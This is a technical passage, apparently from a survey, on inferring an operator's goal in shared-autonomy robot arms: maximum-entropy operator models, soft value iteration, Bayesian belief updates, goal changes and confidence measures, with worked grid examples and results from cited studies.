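A longer list of candidate goals is less likely to leave out the true one, but it makes the goals harder to tell apart. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, simulated noisy operators reaching for objects in random layouts. The software identified the right object 92% of the time with two candidates, 88% with five and 25% with eight. Spacing also matters, since a better arrangement of the eight objects raised that last figure to 54%. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, although Zurek and colleagues note that planning for different goals can run in parallel.

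For a planner that minimizes expected cost, a list of candidate goals that is too long is usually better than one that is too short, because a goal with a probability of 1% barely changes the robot's action. The safest goals to remove are those that are physically impossible at the moment, such as grasping a second object when the gripper is full.

Equal priors are a reasonable start when nothing distinguishes the goals. If the operator drinks from the left cup nine times out of ten, a prior of 0.9 on that cup lets the robot help sooner. But when the operator wants the right cup, their combined pushes must be nine times as likely under that goal as under the left cup before the two goals become equally probable. An overconfident prior therefore makes the robot pull toward the habitual goal for longer.

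Priors from a language model need particular care, because how often it proposes a goal reflects what is common in general and may not suit the operator. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied people guessing which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. A model of their guesses fitted much better with flattened word frequencies than with the raw ones. Robot builders can also flatten a prior by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25.

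Near-duplicate goals distort the prior. *LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) describes the same problem in models of human choice, where adding a copy of an option unduly influences the probabilities. Suppose the camera software detects the left cup twice and the right cup once, and gives all three entries equal weight. The left cup now has a total probability of 2/3. If the gripper is at (0, 4) on the grid, midway between the cups, a step left leaves an expected 1.67 steps and a step right leaves 2.33, so the robot moves left without any evidence from the operator. Duplicates can also prevent the robot from helping. If it waits for one goal to reach a probability of 0.8, two copies of a cup at 0.45 each will never trigger help, although the robot is 90% sure of the cup.

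How to handle duplicate goals depends on where they come from. When a language model proposes the same goal repeatedly, the repetition suggests that the goal is likely, so Fu and colleagues are right to merge the copies and add up their counts. When a camera detects one cup twice, the merged entry should get the prior of a single cup, because adding up the weights would still count the cup twice. Several grasps of the same cup belong under one goal as separate targets. Two cups that stand close together should remain separate goals, or the robot will be unable to choose between them at the end.

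The list also needs a way to represent "none of these". The probabilities must add up to 1, so one goal can look almost certain merely because the others explain the inputs even worse. When Zurek and colleagues moved a simulated arm efficiently toward a goal that was not on its list, the probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1. They solve this by separately measuring how well each goal explains the movement so far. If none explains it well, the operator gets full control and can teach the robot the new goal.

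Fu and colleagues' 90-degree rule is simpler but misses many cases. In Belsare and colleagues' task, an operator reaching between the two front objects would push roughly toward both, so the rule would not apply until the gripper was almost level with them. A builder could instead add a "none of these" entry with a small prior, and assume that an operator with an unknown goal is equally likely to push in any direction. If that prior is too low, the robot keeps pulling toward a wrong goal. If it is too high, the robot will mistake unsteady steering for an unknown goal and withdraw help from the operators who need it most.

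## Modelling how the operator steers toward a goal

After choosing the candidate goals, the builder has to specify the operator model, *p*(*u* | *x*, *g*). The model must allow for mistakes, because people overshoot and push the wrong way. If it gave such inputs a probability of zero, as a model of a perfect operator would, one slip would permanently rule out the true goal. Javdani and colleagues used maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, which allows every mistake but makes higher-cost ones less likely. Optimal control finds the behaviour that minimises a known cost, while inverse optimal control looks for a cost that would explain observed behaviour.

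### From average behaviour to an exponential

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to predict taxi drivers' routes. They described each trajectory by its *features*, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and averaged these over recorded trips. A model of the drivers should reproduce the averages, but many probability distributions over trajectories do. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ *p*(*ξ*) log *p*(*ξ*), where *ξ* is a trajectory. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice favours no trajectory more than the averages require.

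Suppose an operator can reach a cup by one route of 6 steps or by two routes of 8 steps, and averages 6.5 steps. The short route must then have a probability of 0.75. The average does not determine how the other 0.25 is split between the two long routes, and the maximum-entropy distribution gives each of them 0.125.

The general solution uses Lagrange multipliers. Let *θ* be the multiplier for matching the average features, and *μ* the multiplier for making the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each *p*(*ξ*) to zero gives

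−log *p*(*ξ*) − 1 − *θ* · *f*(*ξ*) + *μ* = 0,

where *f*(*ξ*) lists the trajectory's features. Solving for the probability, with a separate distribution for each goal, gives

*p*(*ξ* | *g*) = exp(−*C*(*ξ*)) / *Z*, where *C*(*ξ*) = *θ* · *f*(*ξ*).

The weighted sum of features acts as a cost, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Both depend on the goal. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by *e*, about 2.7. In the example, the short route is six times as probable as either long one, so exp(2*θ*) = 6 and each step adds about 0.9 to the cost.

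The exponential form follows from maximising entropy rather than from observations of drivers. Part of the case for maximising entropy is a guarantee about prediction, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) proved in a general form in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They scored predictions by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what the person did. If an adversary can choose any true behaviour that matches the observed feature averages, the maximum-entropy prediction has the lowest worst-case log-loss.

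In the example, a predictor might assign a probability of 0.20 to one long route and 0.05 to the other. If the operator always takes the less likely one when going the long way, the average loss is 0.96. With an even split, the average loss is 0.74 whichever long route the operator prefers.

The guarantee depends on accurate feature averages, which a handful of demonstrations cannot ensure. It also applies only to predicting movements, and a model can do that well but still be poor at telling goals apart.

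The 2010 version also handles movements with random outcomes by using *causal* entropy, which counts the uncertainty in each choice given only what the person knows at that moment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that ordinary entropy over whole trajectories would also count randomness in the world, so the modelled person would lean toward actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The two versions agree for an arm that moves exactly as commanded.

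### Adding up every route

Computing a probability from the formula requires *Z*, the sum of exp(−*C*(*ξ*)) over every possible trajectory. On the grid, an operator has 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences of six pushes. At 50 updates a second, a five-second movement contains 250 inputs, and even with three options for each, there are more than 10¹¹⁹ possible sequences.

*Soft-minimum value iteration* avoids listing them. The cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its steps, so the total over all routes from a position splits into one part for each first input. Each part is the weight of that step times the total over all routes from the next position. The software starts at the goal, where the remaining cost is zero, and works backward. In logarithms, the calculation is

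*Q*soft(*x*, *u*) = *C*(*x*, *u*) + *V*soft(*x*′)

*V*soft(*x*) = −log Σ exp(−*Q*soft(*x*, *u*)),

where *x*′ is the position that the input leads to and the sum runs over the inputs. The second line is the *soft minimum*. An ordinary minimum would keep only the best input and give the usual cost-to-go. The soft minimum also counts the alternatives, so it is lower where a person has several good options. The probability of an input is then

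*p*(*u* | *x*, *g*) = exp(*V*soft(*x*) − *Q*soft(*x*, *u*)).

The work grows in proportion to the number of positions, inputs and time steps, instead of exponentially with the length of the movement.

Suppose the operator wants the left cup and takes only shortest routes. There are 15 of these, each with 4 steps forward and 2 to the left. Ten start with a step forward and 5 with a step to the left. The soft value at the start is 6 − ln 15 = 3.29, and *Q*soft is 6 − ln 10 = 3.70 for forward and 6 − ln 5 = 4.39 for left. The probabilities are therefore exp(3.29 − 3.70) = 0.67 for forward and exp(3.29 − 4.39) = 0.33 for left. Forward is twice as probable because all the shortest routes are equally probable and twice as many start with a step forward.

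The same scheme handles objects with several grasp poses. Javdani and colleagues compute soft values for each pose, then take the soft minimum over poses to get the object's values. A push toward an awkward grasp on the far side of a mug therefore still counts as a plausible way to reach the mug. For the assistance, they use the ordinary minimum, so the arm heads for the pose with the lowest value.

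### Learning the cost from demonstrations

The weights *θ* can come from recordings of people steering without help. The learning procedure compares two sets of feature counts.

1. Start with any weights and run soft-minimum value iteration backward from the goal.
2. Use the resulting input probabilities to work forward from the start, calculating how often the modelled person passes through each position.
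3. Add up the features the modelled person would collect on average.
4. Raise the cost of features that the model collects more often than the people did, lower the cost of those it collects less often, and repeat.

The procedure stops when the counts match, which is where the demonstrations are most probable under the model. If people's true cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a model with matching counts has the same average cost as they do, even if its weights are wrong. But wrong weights can do harm in situations the demonstrations never reached, because, as Gleave and Toyer point out, many cost functions fit the same demonstrations and may lead to different behaviour in those situations.

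Ziebart and colleagues ran this procedure on taxi trips around Pittsburgh, recorded from 25 drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the kinds of road and turn on a route. The procedure learned a penalty in seconds for each kind of turn and road, plus 1.4 seconds for every road segment. On trips not used for training, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's route, by distance, on 53.0% of trips. The fastest route did so on 43.1%.

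The maximum-entropy method handles imperfect demonstrations better than some other methods do. In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues generated five clumsy attempts at hovering a simulated helicopter. An alternative method searched for a cost under which the attempts would be optimal, but no such cost existed, and the resulting controller performed badly. The maximum-entropy method treated the clumsiness as noise, and its controller did at least as well as the demonstrations.

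Learning a cost also helps when the task changes. *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching* (2016) compared cost-based models with one that learned people's responses directly, using simulated and real data on people who controlled two tasks but could watch only one at a time. The cost-based models predicted better, most clearly after the controlled system's behaviour changed. For a robot arm, an equivalent change would be a different joystick or a faster gripper.

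Fitting trajectories may still be the wrong training objective if the robot needs to infer goals. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, instead adjusted the cost weights to maximise the probability of the true goal given part of a movement. In an object-reaching task, their model gave the true goal as much probability halfway through the movement as a model trained the usual way did at 70%, a large gain for a robot that has to help early. The new objective can have several local optima, so they suggest starting the search from the weights found by the usual training.

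Javdani and colleagues set their distance cost by hand, so their results show how well a hand-made operator model works, but not whether a learned one would work better.

### Continuous movement

A real gripper has no cells to work through, and soft-minimum value iteration becomes intractable. Dragan and Srinivasa used a second-order approximation, also known as Laplace's method, which Javdani and colleagues adopted. It treats the cost near the cheapest trajectory *ξ*\* as a bowl:

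*C*(*ξ*) ≈ *C*(*ξ*\*) + ½(*ξ* − *ξ*\*)ᵀ *H* (*ξ* − *ξ*\*).

*H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The sum over trajectories becomes an integral with a known answer, and taking its logarithm gives

*V*soft(*x*) ≈ *V*(*x*) + ½ log det *H* + constant,

where *V*(*x*) is the ordinary cost-to-go. If the curvature is the same everywhere, the extra terms are the same for every position and input. They then have no effect on which inputs are more probable, and the software can use ordinary values:

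*p*(*u* | *x*, *g*) ∝ exp(*V*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*, *u*)).

With the Javdani distance cost, these values come from the formula that the planner already uses.

On the grid, for an operator at the start who wants the left cup, *V* is 6. A push forward or left has *Q* = 1 + 5 = 6, and a push right has *Q* = 1 + 7 = 8. The exponentials are 1, 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135. They add up to 2.135, so the software divides each by that total:

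| Input | *Q* | exp(*V* − *Q*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 6 | 1 | 0.468 |
| Left | 6 | 1 | 0.468 |
| Right | 8 | 0.135 | 0.063 |

If the operator wants the right cup, the probabilities of pushing left and right are swapped. A push to the left is therefore 7.4 times as probable when the operator wants the left cup as when they want the right one. A push forward is equally probable under both goals, so it gives no information about which cup they want.

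The division is easy to overlook because with exact soft values the probabilities already sum to 1. Suppose the gripper is at (−2, 0), directly in front of the left cup. A forward push lies on a shortest route to either cup, so exp(*V* − *Q*) is 1 for both and doesn't distinguish between them. After normalising, the probability of a forward push is 0.787 if the operator wants the left cup and 0.468 if they want the right one. These figures make more sense, because an operator who wanted the right cup would have pushed to the right about half the time.

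### When ordinary values mislead

The approximation is exact if the arm's movement is linear and its cost quadratic, because the curvature is then constant. It is poor where the costs of the alternative movements don't form a single bowl. If an operator can pass a jug on either side, there are two bowls, and the approximation describes only the one with the lower cost. The curvature also changes where the cost function has a corner, as the Javdani cost does when the gripper comes within *δ* of its target.

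Ordinary values also don't reflect how many routes an input leaves open. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good roads from A to B. One is separate all the way, and the other two share a first stretch before they fork. The full model gives each road a probability of one third. A model based on ordinary values splits the probability evenly at A, so the separate road gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The same model gives different probabilities for the return trip from B to A.

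In the taxi data this made only a modest difference. The ordinary-value model's best guess covered at least 90% of the true distance on 50.4% of trips, against 53.0% for the full model. It also assigned lower probabilities to the drivers' routes, with an average log probability of −7.91 against −6.85. The second comparison matters more for a robot because goal inference depends on those probabilities.

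On the grid, the difference is much larger. The left cup can be reached by 15 six-step routes, the shortest possible, and by 250 eight-step routes. Each eight-step route is 7.4 times less probable than a six-step one, but their total probability is higher. Adding up routes of every length gives probabilities of 0.43 for a push to the left, 0.29 for right and 0.28 for forward. A push to the left is then only 1.5 times as probable from someone who wants the left cup as from someone who wants the right one.

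These figures describe an operator who takes a shortest route only 4% of the time, which is hardly believable. This happens because a cost of 1 per step is too small to discourage wandering when the model counts every detour. A cost that works with ordinary values can therefore be badly wrong with soft ones, so a builder who switches between them has to refit the cost.

*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) also uses a local approximation, but around the trajectory the person took instead of the best one. The method can learn from someone who took the longer way round an obstacle, provided that small changes to the path would not have improved it.

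### The rationality parameter

Most versions of the model multiply the cost by a number *β*, the rationality parameter:

*p*(*u* | *x*, *g*) ∝ exp(−*β* *Q*(*x*, *u*)).

The table gives the resulting probabilities at the start of the grid for an operator who wants the left cup. The last column shows how many times more likely a left push is under that goal than under the other.

| *β* | Forward | Left | Right | Evidence from a left push |
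|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 55 |

One parameter sets how reliably the modelled operator steers toward the goal. At zero, the modelled operator pushes at random, so the robot can't infer anything from the input. At high values, the modelled operator almost never makes a mistake, so one accidental push can make the robot assign high probability to the wrong goal. A low value delays help but seems safer for an operator with a tremor.

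The value of *β* depends on the units of cost, since doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling *β*, so a value from one system can't simply be used in another. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, chose 0.045 because it gave the lowest log-loss in predicting the goal on pilot data. They used the angle between the operator's command and the command an automatic controller would give, instead of a cost-to-go. They also averaged the observations over two seconds so that a brief corrective push had little effect.

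Jain and Argall list reasons why people steer imperfectly, including the interface, physical or cognitive impairments, obstacles and distractions, though their 12 participants were able-bodied novices. These conditions differ between people and from moment to moment, so a single fitted number is at best an average over them. Using one number also assumes that errors are random, so it does not describe someone who always drifts to the right.

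Liu and colleagues' 2026 work on legible motion still uses this exponential model with a rationality parameter. Their version scores only the immediate step, with no cost-to-go. This saves computation, but if the operator has to back away from the cup to get around a jug, the model treats the detour as a mistake.

### Early tests and newer evidence

Some of the early evidence for these models came from people who were not operating a robot. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, learned a cost function from observed walking and used it to predict where people would go next, including in places not in the training data. A robot could then plan paths that balanced its travel time against getting in people's way. Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012), in *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, predicted more accurately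 than simpler methods which of many closely spaced targets on a screen a person was moving the cursor toward.

Both studies support the idea that people's paths reveal their destinations. But walking and using a mouse are well-practised, and neither involves changing control modes. Steering a robot arm with a two-axis joystick is probably noisier, and its detours have different causes.

Newer systems often use other evidence besides joystick input. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) updates its belief from the operator's gaze as well as the arm's motion, and uses the entropy of that belief to set how much the robot does on its own. Jia and colleagues describe AHEAD, which uses hand and head movements to predict what a person will grasp and where they will put it, and Adaptor, which learns an internal representation of intention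 from recorded trajectories. Gaze could help most early in an approach, when joystick pushes toward two cups look alike.

### Other operator models

A planner can use any model that gives the probability of the operator's input for each goal. These models differ mainly in what the builder has to supply.

| Operator model | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | A cost function and a rationality parameter | Misreads people who are following a different cost |
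| Epsilon-greedy | The best input for each goal and one error rate | Treats all mistakes as equally likely |
| Hidden Markov | Input probabilities for each goal or subtask, and the chances of switching | Depends on a switching rate that is hard to know |
| Learned from recordings | Many examples of steering, labelled with their goals | Has little to go on in a new scene |

An epsilon-greedy operator chooses one of the best inputs most of the time and otherwise chooses at random. On the grid, with an error rate of 10%, forward and left each have a probability of 0.483 and right has 0.033, close to the maximum-entropy figures. The models differ more on a real joystick. Under the epsilon-greedy model, a push 5 degrees away from the best direction is as improbable as a push in the opposite direction, so slight unsteadiness counts as a serious error.

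A hidden Markov model allows the operator to change goals. It still needs input probabilities, which can come from a maximum-entropy model. Jain and Argall combine the two, with a 0.1 probability of a new goal at each update. Taken literally, this value means the operator keeps a goal for ten updates on average, so the right value depends on how often the software updates.

The simplest learned model uses counts of people's past moves. Gaurav and Ziebart describe one that estimates the probability of each next position from how often people with the same goal moved there from the same place, with small counts added so that unseen moves do not get zero probability. If the cup moves 10 cm, most of those counts no longer apply. Neural networks can generalise further, but they still need recordings that cover the relevant objects and users. Other learned predictors output goal probabilities directly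 from features such as a movement's peak speed. These can supply a belief over goals, but not the probabilities of user inputs that a full POMDP needs to look ahead.

Javdani and colleagues chose the maximum-entropy model because its cost function can also serve as the robot's. This makes it a good starting point for a builder with a known set of objects and few recordings. The planner already has to calculate a cost-to-go for every goal, so the operator model adds only one parameter, *β*, which the builder can fit with a short pilot study.

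## Updating the goal probabilities as inputs arrive

The operator model gives the probability of each input for each goal, and Bayes' rule uses it to revise the belief. When the operator gives input *u* with the gripper at *x*, the software multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of *u* under that goal. It then rescales the results to sum to 1:

*b*′(*g*) = *p*(*u* | *x*, *g*) *b*(*g*) / Σ *p*(*u* | *x*, *g*′) *b*(*g*′),

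where the sum runs over all the candidate goals *g*′. The new belief *b*′ is the starting belief for the next input, so the software doesn't have to store old inputs.

On the grid with *β* = 1, a left push has a probability of 0.468 if the operator wants the left cup and 0.063 if they want the right one. Starting from equal probabilities, one left push gives the left cup

0.5 × 0.468 / (0.5 × 0.468 + 0.5 × 0.063) = 0.881.

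| Pushes so far | Left cup, *β* = 1 | Left cup, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Left, left | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic is easier with odds. At *β* = 1, each left push multiplies the odds on the left cup by 7.4 and each right push divides them by 7.4, as long as the gripper is between the two cups' columns. The combined effect of the pushes therefore depends only on the number of left pushes minus the number of right pushes.

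A real system updates many times a second. At 50 updates a second, a half-second push counts as 25 inputs. If each multiplied the odds by 7.4, the software would be practically certain of a goal almost at once. The cost of a step therefore has to shrink with its duration. If the designer measures cost in seconds, a one-second push has the same effect on the belief at any update rate.

### When the robot's own motion counts as evidence

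Many systems skip the input-by-input product and use a shortcut that needs only the start position and the current position. It comes from a cancellation. In the maximum-entropy formula, exp(*V*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*, *u*)), the term *Q*(*x*, *u*) includes *V*(*x*′), the value at the position *x*′ that the input leads to. If the gripper really moves to *x*′, the next input's probability contains the same *V*(*x*′) with the opposite sign. The two cancel, and so do all the other values along the path except those at its ends. If every step costs the same under every goal, this leaves

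*p*(*g* | path) ∝ *p*(*g*) exp(*V*(start) − *V*(now)),

with *V* calculated separately for each goal. The cancellation is exact for soft values and approximate for ordinary ones. But it requires that the operator's input moved the gripper. When the robot adds its own movement, the gripper ends up somewhere else, and the shortcut credits the operator with the robot's steps.

Suppose the operator usually drinks from the left cup, so its prior probability is 0.6, and the gripper has gone straight forward to (0, 4), midway between the cups. The operator then lets go of the joystick. The expected remaining distance is 1.8 steps after a step left and 2.2 after a step right, so the robot steps left. The left cup is then 1 step away and the right cup 3. The shortcut multiplies the odds on the left cup by exp((6 − 1) − (6 − 3)) = 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.917 although the operator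 did nothing. In the basic grid example, where only the robot's action moves the gripper, the result would be the same if the operator had pushed right.

Javdani and colleagues describe this as positive feedback, and they avoid it by using the probabilities of the inputs alone:

*p*(inputs | *g*) = *p*(*u*₀ | *x*₀, *g*) × *p*(*u*₁ | *x*₁, *g*) × *p*(*u*₂ | *x*₂, *g*) × …

The gripper's position still matters, because a left push means something different depending on which side of a cup the gripper is on. But the robot's movement is no longer in itself evidence of the operator's goal. In the example, the left cup's probability stays at 0.6 if the operator does nothing and falls to 0.17 if they push right.

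The robot's assistance can still feed back into the goal probabilities. In the Javdani system, staying within *δ* of a target has a lower cost than staying anywhere else, so resting there shifts probability toward that goal. This makes sense when the operator has steered to a cup and is lining up the gripper, but less so when the robot brought the gripper there and the operator is just resting.

Systems that use distance as evidence are more likely to mistake the robot's assistance for evidence of the user's goal. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) describes inverse distance to the nearest goals as a common shortcut. Jain and Argall also use the gripper's distance from each goal, alone in one version of their method and with the joystick inputs in another. In both versions, assistance toward a cup brings the gripper closer to it and so raises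 its probability. Kenny and colleagues update their probabilities from the gripper's motion, which didn't cause this problem in their recordings because the operator did all the steering. They plan to connect the predictions to an assistance system, and would then have to separate the operator's commands from the robot's.

### Goals that change

If the goal is assumed to be fixed, Bayes' rule gives old inputs as much weight as new ones. An operator who pushes left three times and then decides on the right-hand cup needs three pushes to the right just to bring that cup's probability back to 0.5, and by then the gripper may have reached the cups.

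The recursive method of Jain and Argall adds a step before each update to allow for a change of goal. With two goals and a probability *Δ* of a switch, the left cup's probability becomes

(1 − *Δ*) *b*(left) + *Δ* *b*(right),

and the software then applies Bayes' rule as usual. They set *Δ* to 0.1. On the grid, three left pushes followed by two right pushes give the right cup a probability of 0.878 with this value. With a fixed goal, the left cup would still be at 0.881.

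Allowing for goal changes limits how high the probability of any one goal can rise. With *Δ* = 0.1, the probability of the left cup never rises above 0.983, however many times the operator pushes left. A system that updates 50 times a second needs a much smaller *Δ*, about 1/3000 for an operator who changes goals once a minute.

*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) applies the same kind of filter to the output of a vision-language model, whose predictions can fluctuate with the camera view or the person's movements. The filter assigns a probability of 0.90 to the operator keeping the current instruction and 0.025 to switching to each alternative, so a single odd prediction is less likely to change the result.

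### Pauses without input

People stop steering to rest, to change modes, or to watch what the robot does. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, argue that the belief should drift back to equal probabilities during a pause, because the old evidence becomes outdated. They borrowed their method from dynamic field theory, which originated in models of how populations of neurons interact. Leaving out the term for goal changes, the probability *p* of each of *n* goals changes at the rate

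d*p*/d*t* = (1/*n* − *p*) / *τ* + effect of the input.

The first term pulls every goal's probability toward 1/*n* at a rate set by the time constant *τ*. With two goals and no input, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.65 after a time *τ*. Input raises the probabilities of the goals that fit it and lowers the others, based on whether the operator is steering toward the goal, whether the commanded rotation agrees with what an automatic controller would do, and how close the gripper is to the goal. Because the method adds evidence instead of multiplying it as Bayes' rule does, the software has to make sure the results remain valid probabilities.

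Gopinath and Argall compared this method with two others in 500 simulated trials. A simulated operator steered noisily toward one of three to five goals, changed goals repeatedly, and sometimes stopped giving input. Jain and Argall, among others, call the shortcut that uses the start and current positions "memory-based."

| Method | Belief during a pause | Time with the correct top goal |
|---|---|---|
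| Memory-based | Hardly changes | 59.15% |
| Recursive Bayes with goal changes | Drifts to the long-run frequencies of the goal-change model | 87.43% |
| Dynamic field | Drifts to equal probabilities | 87.46% |

The simulation is no reason to prefer the dynamic field over recursive Bayes. The accuracy figures exclude the time without input, when the methods were supposed to differ. Whether they differ then depends on how goal changes are modeled. Under Jain and Argall's rule, a switch is equally likely to lead to any of the other goals, so recursive Bayes also drifts to equal probabilities during a pause if the pause isn't evidence for any goal.

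The belief also probably should not always drift. A pause makes earlier pushes outdated only if the operator may have changed goals, and someone pressing the mode button usually hasn't. With *Δ* = 0.1 and 50 updates a second, a belief of 0.982 would fall to 0.55 in a fifth of a second, well before the operator could finish changing modes. With *Δ* = 1/3000, a two-second pause would lower it only to 0.951. The software can detect when the operator presses the mode button, so it could hold the belief constant during a mode switch.

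### Noisy interfaces and smoothing

The software may receive a different input from the one the operator intended. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation* (2020) points out that both a motor impairment and the limits of the interface can distort the signal's size, direction or timing, and that these errors affect everything that depends on the signal, including goal inference.

A builder can add such slips to the operator model. Suppose one input in five is a random press. The probability of receiving a left push is then 0.8 times the original model's probability plus 0.2 × 1/3. At *β* = 1, one left push raises the left cup's probability to 0.79 instead of 0.881. The change matters more at *β* = 2, where a left push would otherwise count 55 to 1 in favour of the left cup. With slips in the model, it counts about 6 to 1, so one accidental press shifts the goal probabilities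 much less.

A builder can also fit *β* to each operator. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, fitted it separately for 24 people without motor impairments and six with them. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick, and the other half used a sip-and-puff device, which people operate by breathing into a tube. Each participant's own value predicted their goals significantly better than other participants' values did. Joystick users had higher values than sip-and-puff users.

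Among participants with impairments, however, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick, even though it can express more directions at once. Jain suggests that tremor or limited hand movement made its signal noisier. This finding is tentative because only three people with impairments used each device, but it is a reason not to assume that a richer interface always gives better evidence.

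Random slips are easier to handle than lasting ones. If an operator's hand drifts to the right for half a second, the software counts that one mistake as 25 independent inputs. Jain and Argall's two-second averaging reduces the problem, but it also makes the software slower to react when the operator means to change direction. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* smooths the belief instead, keeping 20% of the old belief and taking 80% from the update. If the software normalises the update first, one left push on the grid gives a probability of 0.805. No single input can cut a goal's probability by more than four-fifths, however improbable the input is under that goal.

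### Measuring confidence

An expected-cost planner needs no separate measure of confidence because it uses the whole belief, but predict-then-blend systems need one to decide when and how much to help. The table compares three common measures for beliefs over four goals. Normalised entropy is the entropy of the belief divided by its maximum, so 0 means certainty and 1 means all goals are equally probable.

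| Belief | Largest probability | Gap between the top two | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Measured by entropy, the belief split evenly between two goals is more certain than the one with a single leader, because it rules out two goals. This is misleading for a system that helps with only one goal. A small input could tip an even split either way, and the arm might swing back and forth between two cups. The gap between the top two probabilities is zero for an even split, so it seems the better trigger for such a system. In Jain and Argall's system, assistance starts when the gap reaches 0.3 and is strongest above 0.9.

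The largest probability is the simplest measure, since it should equal the chance that the top goal is correct. A sensible threshold depends on the number of goals. Gopinath and Argall started assistance at 1.2/*n* and let the robot's share of the command reach its maximum of 70% at 1.4/*n*. With five goals, these thresholds are 0.24 and 0.28. If the probabilities were accurate, the robot could supply 70% of the command when its chosen goal had a 72% chance of being wrong.

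All three measures depend on accurate probabilities. When the software gives its top goal a probability of 0.8, that goal should be correct about 80% of the time. *Capability-Aware Arbitration* uses temperature scaling, a standard correction that raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1, with *T* chosen to fit past results. With *T* = 2, a probability of 0.982 for the left cup becomes 0.881. On the grid, with equal priors, this is the same as halving *β*.

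### How often and how early the predictions are correct

Inferring a goal from a robot arm's motion is hard even for people. Jain and Argall replayed 30 recorded movements to 12 novices in scenes with two to four possible goals. The observers could change their answer at any time or say they were not sure, and they tended to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. The version of the software that used both distance and joystick inputs was confidently correct more of the time than the observers were, but the observers did not see the joystick commands.

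Jain and Argall then compared the methods while novices steered without assistance. They counted a prediction as correct only if the probabilities of the top two goals differed by more than 0.3. A method that used only the current distance to each goal was correct least often, because its predictions usually stayed uncertain until the end of the movement. The memory-based method identified the goal earliest. But when operators changed goals, it often gave the wrong goal a high probability, which results in a high log-loss. Assigning a probability of 0.982 to the wrong cup gives a log-loss of 4.0, compared with 2.1 for a probability of 0.881. After a change of goal, recursive Bayes with joystick inputs had significantly lower log-loss than the memory-based method.

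The robot gave no help in these trials, so the feedback error could not occur, and the memory-based method may have looked better than it would have with assistance. When the robot did assist, participants finished significantly faster with the version that used joystick inputs than with the version that used only distance, which is some evidence that better inference leads to better help.

More recent measurements also come mostly from recordings without assistance. In *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of GUIDER, which gives less weight to older evidence about the robot's motion. Five people drove a simulated mobile robot and steered its arm in 25 trials. The researchers measured stability, the share of time the prediction was correct after the first sustained correct prediction. For the arm,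 GUIDER's median stability was between 94% and 100% depending on the task, compared with 69% to 100% for Trajectron, a trajectory forecaster. The difference was 31.4% in a task where the operator changed direction.

On the real arm, Kenny and colleagues found a mean stability of 96.4%. The first sustained correct prediction came an average of 49.6 seconds before the operator tried to grasp the object, when the gripper had moved from 34 cm to 25 cm away from it. This is early enough to be useful, although the operator was slow, taking between 23 and 96 seconds to reach each object. In three of the 20 steps, the prediction was correct from the start, before the operator's movement could have revealed anything about the goal. One of these steps, a choice among three similar tea bags, had the lowest stability of all, at 67.4%.

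A goal estimator can be confident in the wrong goal early in an episode. *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information* (2026) monitored a Bayesian estimator of operators' goals over 60 episodes. The estimator initially ranked the wrong goal highest in all 60, and in 42 it gave that goal a probability above 0.70. The operators had probably just switched goals, so the estimator was still relying on evidence for the previous one. It generally recovered as new evidence came in, but a system that acted on a threshold of 0.70 would have begun most episodes by helping with the wrong goal.

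Waiting for more certainty delays assistance. In the food-spearing study by Javdani and colleagues, a predict-then-act system took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold, and it assisted for only 31% of the time.

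## Choosing an assistance action that serves several goals

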